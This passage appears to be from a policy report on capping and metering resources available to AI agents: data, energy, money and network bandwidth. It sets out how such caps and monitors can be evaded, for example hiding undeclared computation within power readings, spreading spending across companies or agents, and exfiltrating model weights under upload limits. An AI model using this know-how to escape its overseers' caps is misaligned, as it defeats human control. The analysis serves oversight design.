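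*Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), a policy article in *Science*, proposes controlling the data itself through five "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Most biological data would remain open. The strictest controls would apply to the small share most likely to give AI models dangerous abilities, such as data on what makes a virus spread more easily. The proposal has yet to show results, and it could do little about data that is already public. It is more promising for future experiments, because a single laboratory holds the data at first.

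### Data an overseer can still withhold

Secret data stays excludable as long as everyone who has it wants to keep it secret. Sastry and colleagues expected leading AI companies to reveal less about their algorithms than they once did, citing OpenAI's openness about GPT-2 and its secrecy about GPT-4. A single theft or leak may be enough to end such secrecy. Newly generated data, such as a company's records of how people use its products, is similarly excludable until the company shares it.

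A data holder can also let people use data without giving them a copy. UK Biobank, a large British medical database, has a platform where researchers run analyses and take away the results. The holder can log each query and end a researcher's access, much as a cloud company can with rented chips. But someone who asks enough precise questions may still be able to reconstruct individual records.

Some data, unlike a virus's genome, loses its value when circumstances change. A company cannot get back a stolen password, but it can make every copy useless by changing the password. Live market prices lose value to a trader within seconds, so a data provider can exclude a former customer by cutting off the feed.

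An agent's developer can combine these methods by giving the agent temporary passwords, letting it query a database but not download it, and erasing its memory after each task. This works as long as every copy stays on machines that the developer controls. An agent that can send email can put a copy out of the developer's reach.

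## Energy

Energy can't be copied to get around a cap, as data often can, so anyone who wants more has to generate or buy it. Every chip also needs energy, which makes it look like an easy resource to cap. It is harder to say what the cap would achieve, because an overseer of AI mostly cares about energy as a proxy for computation.

### Joules, meters and switches

Joules from a gas turbine and a solar panel can be added directly, whichever chips use them, so energy needs no conversion unit like the H100-equivalent. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A limit in kilowatts therefore restricts how fast computers can work, while a limit in kilowatt-hours restricts how much they can do in a month or a year.

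Utilities meter their large customers to bill them, but nobody has a reliable world total for data centres' electricity use. *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (Our World in Data, 2026) compares two estimates for 2025. The International Energy Agency puts the total at 485 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), while the Energy Institute, using figures from S&P Global, puts it at 788. Only the higher figure includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably accounts for 150 to 200 terawatt-hours, but that still leaves a gap of more than 100. The individual meters may all be accurate, but no overseer collects the readings, and an electricity bill does not record what the customer's computers were doing. Undeclared sites are a separate problem, because only large ones stand out by their power draw.

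Energy is also easy to cut off. A utility can disconnect a customer, and the size of a site's grid connection already limits how much it can draw. A site with a 1-megawatt connection can draw at most 8.76 gigawatt-hours from the grid in a year. Power can also be cut partially. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at an Oracle data centre in which software slowed or paused less urgent jobs and reduced the site's power draw by 25 per cent for three hours. The operator cooperated in that trial. An unwilling operator could switch to backup generators, which most data centres keep for power cuts, so an overseer who wants to stop the chips has to control every source of power on the site.

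### From joules to operations

To turn an energy reading into a count of operations, an overseer has to know how much energy each operation takes. Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power draw as

P = r × F + P₀

where P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the overhead, meaning the power that goes on anything other than computation. Suppose a chip performs 200 trillion operations per second at 1.5 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule) and has an overhead of 80 watts. It draws 300 + 80 = 380 watts. An inspector who knew r and P₀ could work backwards from 380 watts to 200 trillion operations.

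r varies even on a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on an Nvidia A100 for 60 combinations of number format, input values and memory location. The lowest result was 0.786 picojoules per operation, in an 8-bit format, and the highest was 19.5, in a 32-bit format. The format alone changed the energy by a factor of 13.5. Input values changed it by a factor of 1.9, because transistors use energy when they switch and some numbers cause more switching than others. Memory location hardly mattered for the type of calculation they tested. Within a single 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

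For 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, the full range gives 2.2 to 54 GWh. If the overseer knows that all the work was in the 16-bit format, the range narrows to between 3.1 and 6.1 GWh. Conversely, a reading of 6 GWh could correspond to anything from 1.1 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25 operations, or about a tenth of the threshold to nearly three times it. Knowing the format narrows this to between 1.0 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25.

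These figures cover only the chips. A meter at the site entrance also measures the power used by the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the chips account for about 40 per cent of the power in AI data centres, so a 16-bit run of 10^25 operations on A100s would register as roughly 8 to 15 GWh on that meter.

### What a power reading cannot rule out

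Power readings appeal to treaty designers because a meter outside the chip does not rely on hardware or software that the operator controls. Baker and colleagues suggest fitting such meters to existing data centres to check that the jobs an operator declares add up to the total work the site performed.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how good this check can be. They assume that the meter is honest and that the operator really did the work it declared, and ask how much more it could have done. Their answer is a ratio:

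β = the largest undeclared computation consistent with the reading ÷ the most the machine could have computed in the same time

The ratio's denominator is the machine's capacity in the declared number format. β can exceed 1 because the chip is faster in some other formats.

With only the power reading and a check on the declared format, β is 1.16 in the worst case, when the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the machine's capacity, or about 131 trillion operations per second on an A100. Honest work at that rate could draw anything from 1.10 to 2.19 watts per trillion operations per second, which leaves the verifier unsure about 143 watts. Uncertainty about the overhead adds 41 watts. At 0.51 picojoules, the lowest energy the researchers allow for an undeclared operation, those 184 watts could power about 361 trillion operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity of 312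 trillion.

This upper bound is cautious because it combines the worst value of each quantity, and there may be no real workload that reaches them all at once. In a test on an actual chip, the researchers hid 0.41 of its capacity. This was the worst case they could demonstrate, and it is about a third of the bound but still far too large for a strict treaty.

More information and narrower assumptions lower the bound:

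| What the verifier has, with each row adding to the one above | β in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Power reading and a check on the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Re-runs the declared work on its own chips, knowing the original chip's operating conditions | 0.34 |
| Assumes that undeclared work costs at least as much energy as two language-model workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| Assumes that the chip has the overhead of one already at work | 0.059 |

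Re-running the work is the main way a verifier could reduce the uncertainty, but it achieves little unless the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage and so the energy per operation. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no method of observing the clock that a verifier could deploy today. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what a cheat would do and how the chip behaves, so 0.059 is a bound for a favourable case.

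If the same ratios applied to a cluster of 10,000 A100s over 30 days, the cluster's capacity would be about 8 × 10^24 operations. A β of 1.16 would leave room for 9 × 10^24 undeclared operations, and a β of 0.34 for nearly 3 × 10^24. Both exceed the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty. A β of 0.059 would leave room for 5 × 10^23 over the 30 days, which is below the limit, but the undeclared total could exceed the limit after about nine weeks.

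The ratios may not carry over neatly to other chips or to external meters. They come from one model of chip, and the researchers read its energy use from a sensor on the chip. An external meter would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply. How to extend the bound to a whole facility remains an open question.

### What an energy cap guarantees

An energy cap does not require the overseer to know exactly how many operations took place. Every operation costs some energy, so a cap of E joules limits the total to

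operations ≤ E ÷ r_min

where r_min is the lowest energy per operation that the chips can achieve. If that is 0.786 picojoules, a site full of A100s that receives no more than 2.2 GWh can't exceed 10^25 operations, whatever its operator does.

The guarantee greatly restricts honest developers. A developer who works in 16-bit, and whose chips receive 40 per cent of the site's electricity, would get only 1.4 to 2.9 × 10^24 operations from 2.2 GWh. To let every such developer reach 10^25 operations, the overseer would have to raise the cap to about 15 GWh, which would raise the guaranteed maximum to about 7 × 10^25. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because the figure of 0.786 comes from multiplying zeros, which is not useful work.

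The limit also loosens as chips improve. An A100 is rated at 400 watts, or about 1.3 picojoules per operation at its peak 16-bit speed. The newer H100 is rated at 700 watts but is about three times as fast, so it needs only about 0.7 picojoules. An operator who replaced A100s with H100s could do nearly twice as many operations under the same cap. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, but it is many millions of times lower than what today's chips use, so it is of no practical help to an overseer.

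Better algorithms weaken caps on both energy and operations, but better chips weaken only energy caps. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that improvements in software and hardware have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. If that continued, a fixed energy allowance would cover at least 100 times as many of the same tasks after two years. An overseer could lower the cap to compensate, but would have to do so often.

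A single agent uses little energy. Our World in Data cites IEA estimates that a standard request to an agent uses about 1.1 watt-hours and that a request involving reasoning uses about 50. Fifty watt-hours would run a 2-kilowatt heater for 90 seconds and cost about a cent. An allowance of 1 kilowatt-hour a day would cover 20 reasoning requests or about 900 standard ones, and any one of them might be enough to delete a company's codebase. An energy cap low enough to prevent that would also keep the agent from doing anything useful.

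Energy is a better guide to physical work. Lifting a tonne by 100 metres takes at least 0.27 kilowatt-hours, and no improvement in algorithms will change that. A robot with a small battery can do only a limited amount of work before it has to recharge. But an agent that hires a crane uses the contractor's diesel, which does not appear on the agent's own meter.

### Generating power on site

A data centre with its own power station can use electricity that never passes through the utility's meter. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, explains that AI companies have turned to generating power on site, typically with natural gas, because they could not get grid connections quickly enough. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

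The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply around 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That would be 5 to 9 per cent of the 290 gigawatts that the consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts for all data centres that year. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's report, puts proposed on-site capacity at 70 gigawatts, of which only 5.6 are under construction.

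Cost and delay explain part of the difference. An on-site gas plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than a data centre's demand to supply it reliably, and new gas turbines take about five years to arrive. The owners of most data centres still prefer the grid, according to the IEA, but a strict cap on grid electricity would give them a reason to reconsider.

On-site generation is easier to hide from a utility than from a government. Gas usually arrives through a pipeline with its own meter. Turbines also pollute the air, and Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that found nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in neighbourhoods near xAI's site in Memphis after the turbines went in. Solar panels need no fuel, but enough of them to run a 100-megawatt site would cover several square kilometres. An overseer with access to the building could meter the cables that feed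 the computers, wherever the power comes from, but a regulator that relies on utility records would miss power generated on site.

### Energy as a lever on AI

The argument for using energy rules to govern AI is that large amounts of electricity are hard to obtain in one place. A large data centre needs land, transformers and usually a grid connection, and it often needs official permission for each. Governments already regulate electricity and can ration it in an emergency, so they could require operators who want a large connection to disclose what the site is for, or to prove that they can shut it down. Such rules would also catch some evasion that export controls miss, because smuggled chips need as much power as legal ones.

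There are precedents, although none concerns AI safety. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate electricity rate for cryptocurrency mining, and can charge customers differently if it discovers that they connected for another purpose and then started mining. Singapore allocates new data-centre capacity through a competitive process that favours greener projects.

However, energy supply is much less concentrated than chip production, since countries that cannot make advanced chips can still build power stations. Higher electricity prices would not restrain developers much, either. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment, which gives 1.75 kilowatts for an H100. Running it for a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $2,300, while the chip costs about $31,000 at the price Scher and colleagues assume. A tax that doubled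 the price of electricity would be a minor expense for a developer who had already paid for the chips, so an overseer would have to restrict the quantity of electricity instead.

Another objection is that most electricity in data centres goes to other things, such as video streaming and online banking, so a limit on the whole sector would mainly affect people who have nothing to do with AI. This is still true, but probably not for much longer. Gartner's figures, with forecasts for 2026 and 2027, are as follows:

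| Electricity use in terawatt-hours | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 95 | 175 | 258 |
| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 | 200 |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | 195 | 243 |
| AI servers as a share of everything | 21% | 31% | 37% |
| AI servers as a share of all servers | 33% | 47% | 56% |

The last row is the fairer comparison, because AI servers need cooling too. It also agrees with the IEA's estimate that AI-focused data centres used 155 of the sector's 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or about a third. If AI servers account for a proportionate share of the cooling, AI will use most of the electricity in data centres next year.

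A sector-wide limit would still be a poor way to prevent large training runs. Our World in Data cites an estimate that training Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025, took 0.31 terawatt-hours. If a government froze AI's electricity use at the 2025 level of 155 terawatt-hours, developers could in principle use that electricity for 500 such runs. Inference currently uses most of it, but developers could serve fewer customers and train more. To limit training, the overseer would need limits on individual sites or runs, and some way of telling what each site is doing.

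A site's total power use is not enough to identify what its chips are doing because, as Ansari notes, climate simulation or financial modelling can look the same as other computing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use if a government were trying to deceive the inspectors, but easier if the inspectors had temporary access to the code.

### What data centres have to report

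The European Union has the firmest reporting rules that Tanner and colleagues describe in their briefing for a November 2025 meeting. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires large data centres to report their total use of energy, water and renewable power. The requirement covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, far below the 10 megawatts at which satellite searches start to miss sites. But the reports are annual, far too infrequent to catch a training run that lasts a few days.

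Most other frameworks are voluntary. The ISO/IEC 30134 standards define measures such as power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A site with a value of 1.25 delivers 80 per cent of its electricity to the computers. This measure would help an overseer allow for cooling, but the standards do not separate AI from other computing. IEEE P7100, a standard that would separate them, was still in development when Tanner and colleagues wrote.

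Legal analysts cited by Tanner and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as also requiring developers of general-purpose models to report each model's known or estimated energy consumption. A regulator could compare this with the number of operations the developer declares. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 operations, all in 16-bit on A100s, and 40 GWh of electricity used by the chips. That is 18 picojoules per operation, eight times the highest figure Kimpson and colleagues measured for that format, so the regulator would have good reason to ask what the rest of the energy was used for. A developer could avoid the question by falsely reporting 4 GWh, unless the regulator also had a meter reading.

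## Money

Agents and their developers usually have to pay for electricity and chips, so an overseer could limit what they spend instead of metering each thing they buy. Governments and banks also have far more practice counting, tracing and freezing money than anyone has with compute.

### Dollars add up, but prices change

Money has a clearer unit than any other resource an agent might hold. Two accounts with $100 each together hold as much as one with $200, and the count doesn't depend on a choice of number format. Amounts in different currencies convert at market rates. Debt is the main complication. An agent with $500 in its account and $400 of unpaid bills has a net worth of $100, but it can spend $500 today. It would break a $100 cap on its balance even though it complied with a $100 cap on net worth.

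But money measures what something costs, not what it can do. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every two to two and a half years, a fixed budget of $1,000 a year will buy four to six times as many operations after five years. An overseer who wanted to hold an agent's compute steady would have to keep cutting its budget.

### Who can see a payment, and who can stop it

Money in a bank account is an entry in the bank's ledger. When a customer orders a payment, the bank checks that the order is genuine and that the account has enough in it, then reduces the balance and passes the payment on to the recipient's bank. No money moves until the bank changes its ledger, so the bank can refuse the payment, and a court can order it to freeze the account. Banks also have to identify their customers. American rules cited by Arbel and colleagues require a bank to have procedures that let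 it form a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity. But each bank sees only the accounts it holds, much as each cloud company sees only its own part of an agent's computing.

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. Its ledger is a blockchain, a record that many computers keep and anyone can read. To pay, the holder signs a transfer with a private key, a secret number that works like a password, and the network records the transfer without a bank's approval. The record shows addresses rather than names, so an outsider can follow the money without knowing whose it is. Issuers of the largest stablecoins have built in a way to block an address. The holder then cannot move the tokens, and the issuer can refuse to redeem them.

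Bitcoin has a public ledger too, but no issuer. The network accepts any transfer with a valid signature, and nobody can block an address. An overseer can watch the money and wait until the holder tries to change it into dollars at a company that identifies its customers, or it can obtain the private key. Authorities sometimes seize bitcoin, and in 2025 they took about $15 billion of it from the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate.

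An outsider can therefore see a bitcoin payment more easily than a bank transfer, but has much less chance of stopping it. Cash is even harder to see and to stop because it has no ledger, although an agent would need a person to carry it.

### How much illicit money the authorities catch

Financial monitoring is the most mature example of a metering system that people try to evade. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that between 2010 and 2014 European authorities froze about €2.4 billion of criminal assets a year, or 2.2 per cent of illicit markets worth €110 billion, and finally confiscated only 1.1 per cent, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*.

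The share of criminal revenue that is seized has not clearly improved. Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* describes a report from the early 2020s that put the share at 2.2 to 4.4 per cent. The range is wide because estimates of criminal revenue ran from €92 billion to €188 billion a year. According to the report, no fully reliable data exist and even €188 billion is an underestimate, so the true share may be below 2.2 per cent. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025), an anti-corruption organisation, cites a confiscation rate of about 2 per cent.

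Researchers at Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, estimate that authorities and companies seized about 11 per cent of illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *Binance Research* (2026). Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, was among the companies that took action. The rate could plausibly be higher than for ordinary money, because cryptocurrency has a public ledger and an issuer such as Tether can freeze funds. But Binance has an interest in reporting a high rate, and its claim that the rate is 55 times that for ordinary money implies a baseline of only 0.2 per cent. Binance's rate is five times Europol's figure of 2.2 per cent. Digital Today's *Binance says 2025 illicit crypto recovery rate 11 percent* adds that the analysis firm Chainalysis had already distanced itself from other Binance statistics, which left out stolen funds and ransomware payments.

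These are rates of seizure, and the rate of detection is probably higher. The Basel Institute on Governance points out that authorities may notice a payment but fail to prove a crime, or the money may be gone before they can act. The figures also leave out crimes that never happened because a bank refused to open an account. They are fairly strong evidence that it is hard to take money back from people who hide it, even with a perfect unit and a century of practice. They are much weaker evidence about how hard it is to refuse a payment, which is all a developer has to do if its agent can spend from only one account.

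### How agents pay in 2026

Agents can now spend money in two main ways. They can have permission to use somebody else's account, or they can control a digital wallet of their own.

AP2, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, takes the first approach. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses "mandates", which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. If the user is present, the user approves the final basket. If not, a purchase works roughly like this:

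1. The agent drafts a set of constraints, such as running shoes for less than $120. The user approves them on a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of its contents.
3. The agent signs a mandate for that exact basket and another for the payment.
4. The merchant checks the basket against the user's constraints. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment, and only then releases a credential for it.
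5. The merchant and the payment processor issue receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the checks in step 4 have to run in ordinary code that the agent does not control. An agent must also not reuse an approval for a second purchase unless the first was rejected, but this rule is harder to enforce because the specification makes the agent responsible for following it. The company with the payment details could catch a repeat if it kept a record of earlier mandates. It would also need that record to enforce a limit on total spending across many purchases, and it would still miss payments that went through a different company.

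x402, which the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase designed, takes the second approach. An agent asks a website for something, and the site replies with the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent signs a transfer, usually in a stablecoin. An intermediary called a facilitator then verifies and settles the payment, as *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes, and the site delivers. Fachler, writing for the foundation behind the Stellar blockchain, explains that the agent can buy data, content or computing this way without a subscription or an account that a person set up in advance.

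The easiest way to cap such an agent's spending is to put little money in its wallet, but this works only until someone else pays in. The Linux Foundation (2026), which launched a body to oversee the x402 payment protocol, says the protocol lets agents receive payments as well as send them. An agent that sells a service can therefore refill its own wallet.

The payments are also tiny. According to Spark's *x402*, Coinbase reported 165 million transactions worth about $50 million by April 2026, an average of 30 cents each. No person could review them one by one, and a limit of $1 per payment would do little to restrict total spending, since 10,000 payments of 30 cents come to $3,000.

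*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol, caps total spending instead. It gives an agent daily, weekly and monthly budgets, requires a biometric check from the owner to raise them, and includes an emergency freeze. One of its test scenarios is an agent that rents cloud computers, as Foster's agent was doing when it exceeded its budget before anyone saw the cost. A budget that the payment software checks before each purchase would prevent that if all the agent's spending goes through the software.

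Such checks can fail even when every step follows the rules. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined four protocols, including x402, and found that individually valid steps can combine into inconsistent results for authorisation, payment or delivery. One reason is that these stages may involve different companies at different times. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* suggests keeping a single record that links each payment to the authority behind it, the budget, the seller's identity and the receipt.

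### Whose money is it?

A ledger records which account paid, but agents may share an account or use several. A cap on an agent's money therefore needs a rule about whose money counts. Existing protocols supply only part of such a rule. For example, AP2's current specification does not cover passing mandates from one agent to another.

Arbel and colleagues would treat an agent's money as the property of the agent-run company described earlier, which they call an "A-corp". A public registry would list the company's human owners and the keys its agents use to sign. The agent in charge could give others narrower permissions, for example to make purchases of up to $100. A seller would check the signature and the limit against the registry, and a purchase outside the limit would fail.

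Every properly signed payment would count as the company's, even if a subordinate agent had misused its permission, so the agents in charge would have a strong reason to grant permissions carefully. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents to use such companies for significant transactions, and require businesses to check that they do. An agent copy that escaped from its company would then struggle to buy compute, because sellers would have no legal protection in dealing with it.

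The limit on the company's account matters more for a cap than the limits on individual permissions, because a seller who checks one agent's permission cannot see what the other agents are spending.

The proposal has several difficulties, some of which its authors raise:

- An owner could set up many companies. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage this. That seems optimistic if each new company brings another $1 million of permitted spending. An overseer could add up the companies with the same registered owner, but would miss any held in a friend's name.
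- Agents in different companies may share a goal. Moving money from one company to the other would then cost them nothing, and would put it beyond the reach of a penalty or cap on the first. Courts can reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors, but somebody has to notice them.
- Some sellers prefer not to know who is paying. Arbel and colleagues would make businesses that fail to check share the liability, which would deter ordinary companies more than criminal ones.
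- Agents may pay each other in kind. The agent in charge could reward a subordinate by letting it use some of the company's compute for its own purposes, and the company's bank statement would show only a bill for compute.

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to make agents liable for harm, and they want it to let agents build up wealth lawfully. They argue that an agent with a legitimate way to prosper has less to gain from going rogue, and that a court can confiscate what it owns. This would be less reassuring to someone who wants a cap on agents' wealth because they think wealthy agents are dangerous. Arbel and colleagues also mention that voters could tie a company's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness, which would effectively be a cap.

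### What money buys, and what agents can get without it

Money is special among the resources because it buys most of the others, including the labour of people who can act for an agent. If an agent buys amounts x₁, x₂ and so on of different resources at prices p₁, p₂ and so on, a spending cap of M means that

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ ≤ M

Prices give the overseer a common unit for resources as different as chips and customer records, so it does not need a separate meter for each. If chips rent for $3 an hour, the agent that used 100 chip-hours on its developer's cluster and rented 180 more from three cloud companies spent $540 on the rented hours. None of the cloud companies could see the total, but the issuer of the agent's payment card could. A $150 weekly limit on the card would have held the agent to 50 rented hours a week.

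A spending cap limits how much an agent spends in total, but not what it buys. The same $150 could pay for 50 chip-hours or a stolen password. Dangerous purchases can also be cheap, as removing the safety training from Llama 2 Chat cost $200. An overseer who worries about particular purchases needs to limit those as well.

The cap also misses anything the agent gets without paying at the time:

- Credit. A cloud company that bills at the end of the month lets an agent use $10,000 of computing before any payment reaches the card.
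- Barter. An agent could write software for a company in return for time on its chips.
- Gifts. A supporter could give the agent a data set, or an account with computing already paid for.
- Unpaid help. A volunteer who runs errands for an agent leaves no trace in any ledger.

An overseer can count credit as spending when the agent takes on the debt, as long as lenders report it. Barter and gifts can count at their market price, as donated goods do under campaign finance law, but only if someone declares or discovers them. Unpaid help is the hardest to include because it often has no market price. An agent that is good at persuading people may need little money, and the cap does not cover anything it steals.

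Some activities require permission, and an agent that lacks it cannot compensate with a larger budget. Arbel and colleagues note that operating heavy machinery can require a licence and that certain investments are open only to approved investors.

### Money as a trigger for legal duties

American lawmakers have used money to decide which AI developers have extra duties, usually together with a compute threshold. California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules to developers above its compute threshold whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The bill originally had no revenue test. An Assembly committee added one of $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

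New York and Illinois have followed. Illinois's governor signed its act in July, and it is the first of the three to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| Law or proposal | Money test | Compute test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million | 10^26 operations | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Revenue above $500 million, and a model that cost more than $100 million in compute | 10^26 operations | Enacted |
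| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Revenue above $500 million | 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | More than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development | None | Proposal |

Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to investors and tax authorities, but it is a poor measure of what a developer can build. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a model as large as any of its rivals' and remain below a revenue threshold. Training with 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million in 2024, by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, but as compute gets cheaper, New York's cost test will miss models that are above the compute threshold.

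Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a trigger based on a company's spending instead of training compute. For example, it could cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that training compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it has more time to reason. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold. A company's total spending would include the cost of improving its models by any technique. Spending also changes more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to revise the threshold less often.

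A company might try to divide its research among several subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and that so few developers spend this much that such a split would be obvious. Their argument is convincing for the handful of companies they have in mind, but it would be much less convincing for a cap on millions of agents.

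Deciding what counts as AI research may be harder. If a cluster serves customers by day and trains models by night, an accountant has to divide its cost between the two. As with training compute, a developer could shrink its reported total by relabelling some of its work. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition is broad, but it depends partly on the aim of the research, which a ledger does not record.

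Ball and Ramakrishnan consider another objection more worrying. If dangerous abilities become cheap, a small company or a criminal group could build a harmful system for far less than $1 billion. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

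## Network access and actuators

An agent must send a message to another computer to spend money, rent chips or copy a file to another machine. Network access lets it send these messages, and actuators carry out the ones that call for moving or making something in the physical world. An overseer can count and disconnect network connections and actuators, but it is much harder to quantify what an agent achieves through them.

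### Bits, bandwidth and capacity

The bit is the unit of information. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives, and five bits settle a choice among 32, because 2^5 = 32. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used this unit to measure how much a channel can carry. One of his examples is a teletype, a typewriter that transmits each keystroke down a wire. If it has 32 symbols of equal duration and sends n of them per second, its capacity is 5n bits per second. For any channel without noise, he defined capacity as

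C = the limit, as T grows, of log₂ N(T) ÷ T

where N(T) is the number of different signals the channel could carry in T seconds. Capacity is the maximum rate, and a sender may use much less of it.

Noise lowers the maximum. The capacity of a noisy channel is the highest rate at which a receiver can still recover messages with as few errors as anyone cares to demand. For a channel with random background noise, such as a simple telephone line, it is

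C = B × log₂(1 + S)

where B is the range of frequencies the channel carries, in hertz, and S is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A line that carries 3,000 hertz, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second. "Bandwidth" originally meant B, but network engineers also use it for the data rate of a connection, and a bandwidth cap is a limit on that rate.

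A channel with capacity C can carry at most C × t bits in t seconds. A 1-terabyte model file contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so sending it out of a data centre at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. If the operator discovers the theft after a week and cuts the connection, the thief has less than 8 per cent of the file. This limit does not depend on how the thief broke in. Compression could shorten the time, but trained models are generally harder to compress than text.

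Bandwidth is one of the easier resources to meter. Rates add up, so two 1-megabit-per-second cables carry 2 megabits per second between them, and a cable that physically cannot go faster limits the rate without a separate control. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests splitting the signal from each outgoing fibre so that several independent devices can count the data. The overseer also has to control what people carry out, because someone who takes ten minutes to remove a 1-terabyte drive has moved data at about 13 gigabits per second. The proposal therefore includes a building with one entrance and a search of everyone who leaves.

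Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that hold its models. It expected to lower them over time until a thief would struggle to copy a model out before someone noticed. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) goes further and calls for limits enforced in hardware, which would hold even if nobody detected the attempt. It warns that such limits work only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

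### Leaving room for the model's answers

Whether that condition holds depends on how many people use the model. Suppose a 1-terabyte model produces a trillion tokens over its lifetime. At about 17 bits per token, its answers would total roughly 2 terabytes, twice the size of the model. A limit on outgoing data high enough to allow all those answers would therefore eventually allow enough data out to copy the whole model.

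Compression makes the limit more practical. If computers inside and outside the data centre both have a copy of a weaker model, they need to transmit only what that model did not predict. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, losslessly compressed chat text to about 9 per cent of its original size this way. The trillion tokens would then take about 190 gigabytes, less than a fifth of the model's size.

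A popular model might produce that much in a day. With 100 million users who each receive 10,000 tokens daily, the connection would have to carry about 17 megabits per second even after compression, and a thief who controlled all of it could steal the model in five or six days. A thief would probably control much less, because users would notice if their answers stopped making sense. With 1 per cent of the connection, the theft would take about a year and a half.

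In 2024, a researcher at Redwood Research guessed that the idea had about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ensuring that an attacker would have to enter the building, and a 60 per cent chance of being a useful defence even without that guarantee. The idea is better suited to a developer's most capable model, especially if few people have access to it, than to a cheap model available to everyone.

An upload limit also protects only against theft of the model file. Redwood Research acknowledges that an intruder could instead run the model where it is. The intruder would then need to send out only the results.

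### What fits into 216 bits

The order "Buy 10,000 shares at market" has 27 characters, or 216 bits at 8 bits per character. A 1-megabit-per-second connection sends it in about a fifth of a millisecond. In the 93 days it takes to send the model file, the same connection could carry 37 billion such orders. A message that persuades an employee to reveal a password doesn't have to be much longer.

Shannon left the meaning of messages out of his theory, calling it "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, distinguished three problems: how accurately symbols arrive, how well they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively that meaning changes the receiver's conduct. An overseer who caps bandwidth is measuring at the level of the first problem, but mostly cares about how messages change the receiver's conduct.

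Weaver points out that any limit on symbols also limits meaning and effect, which is why cutting a connection completely is so effective. But a limit above zero constrains meaning and effect only very loosely, because 216 bits are enough to pick out any one of about 10^65 messages.

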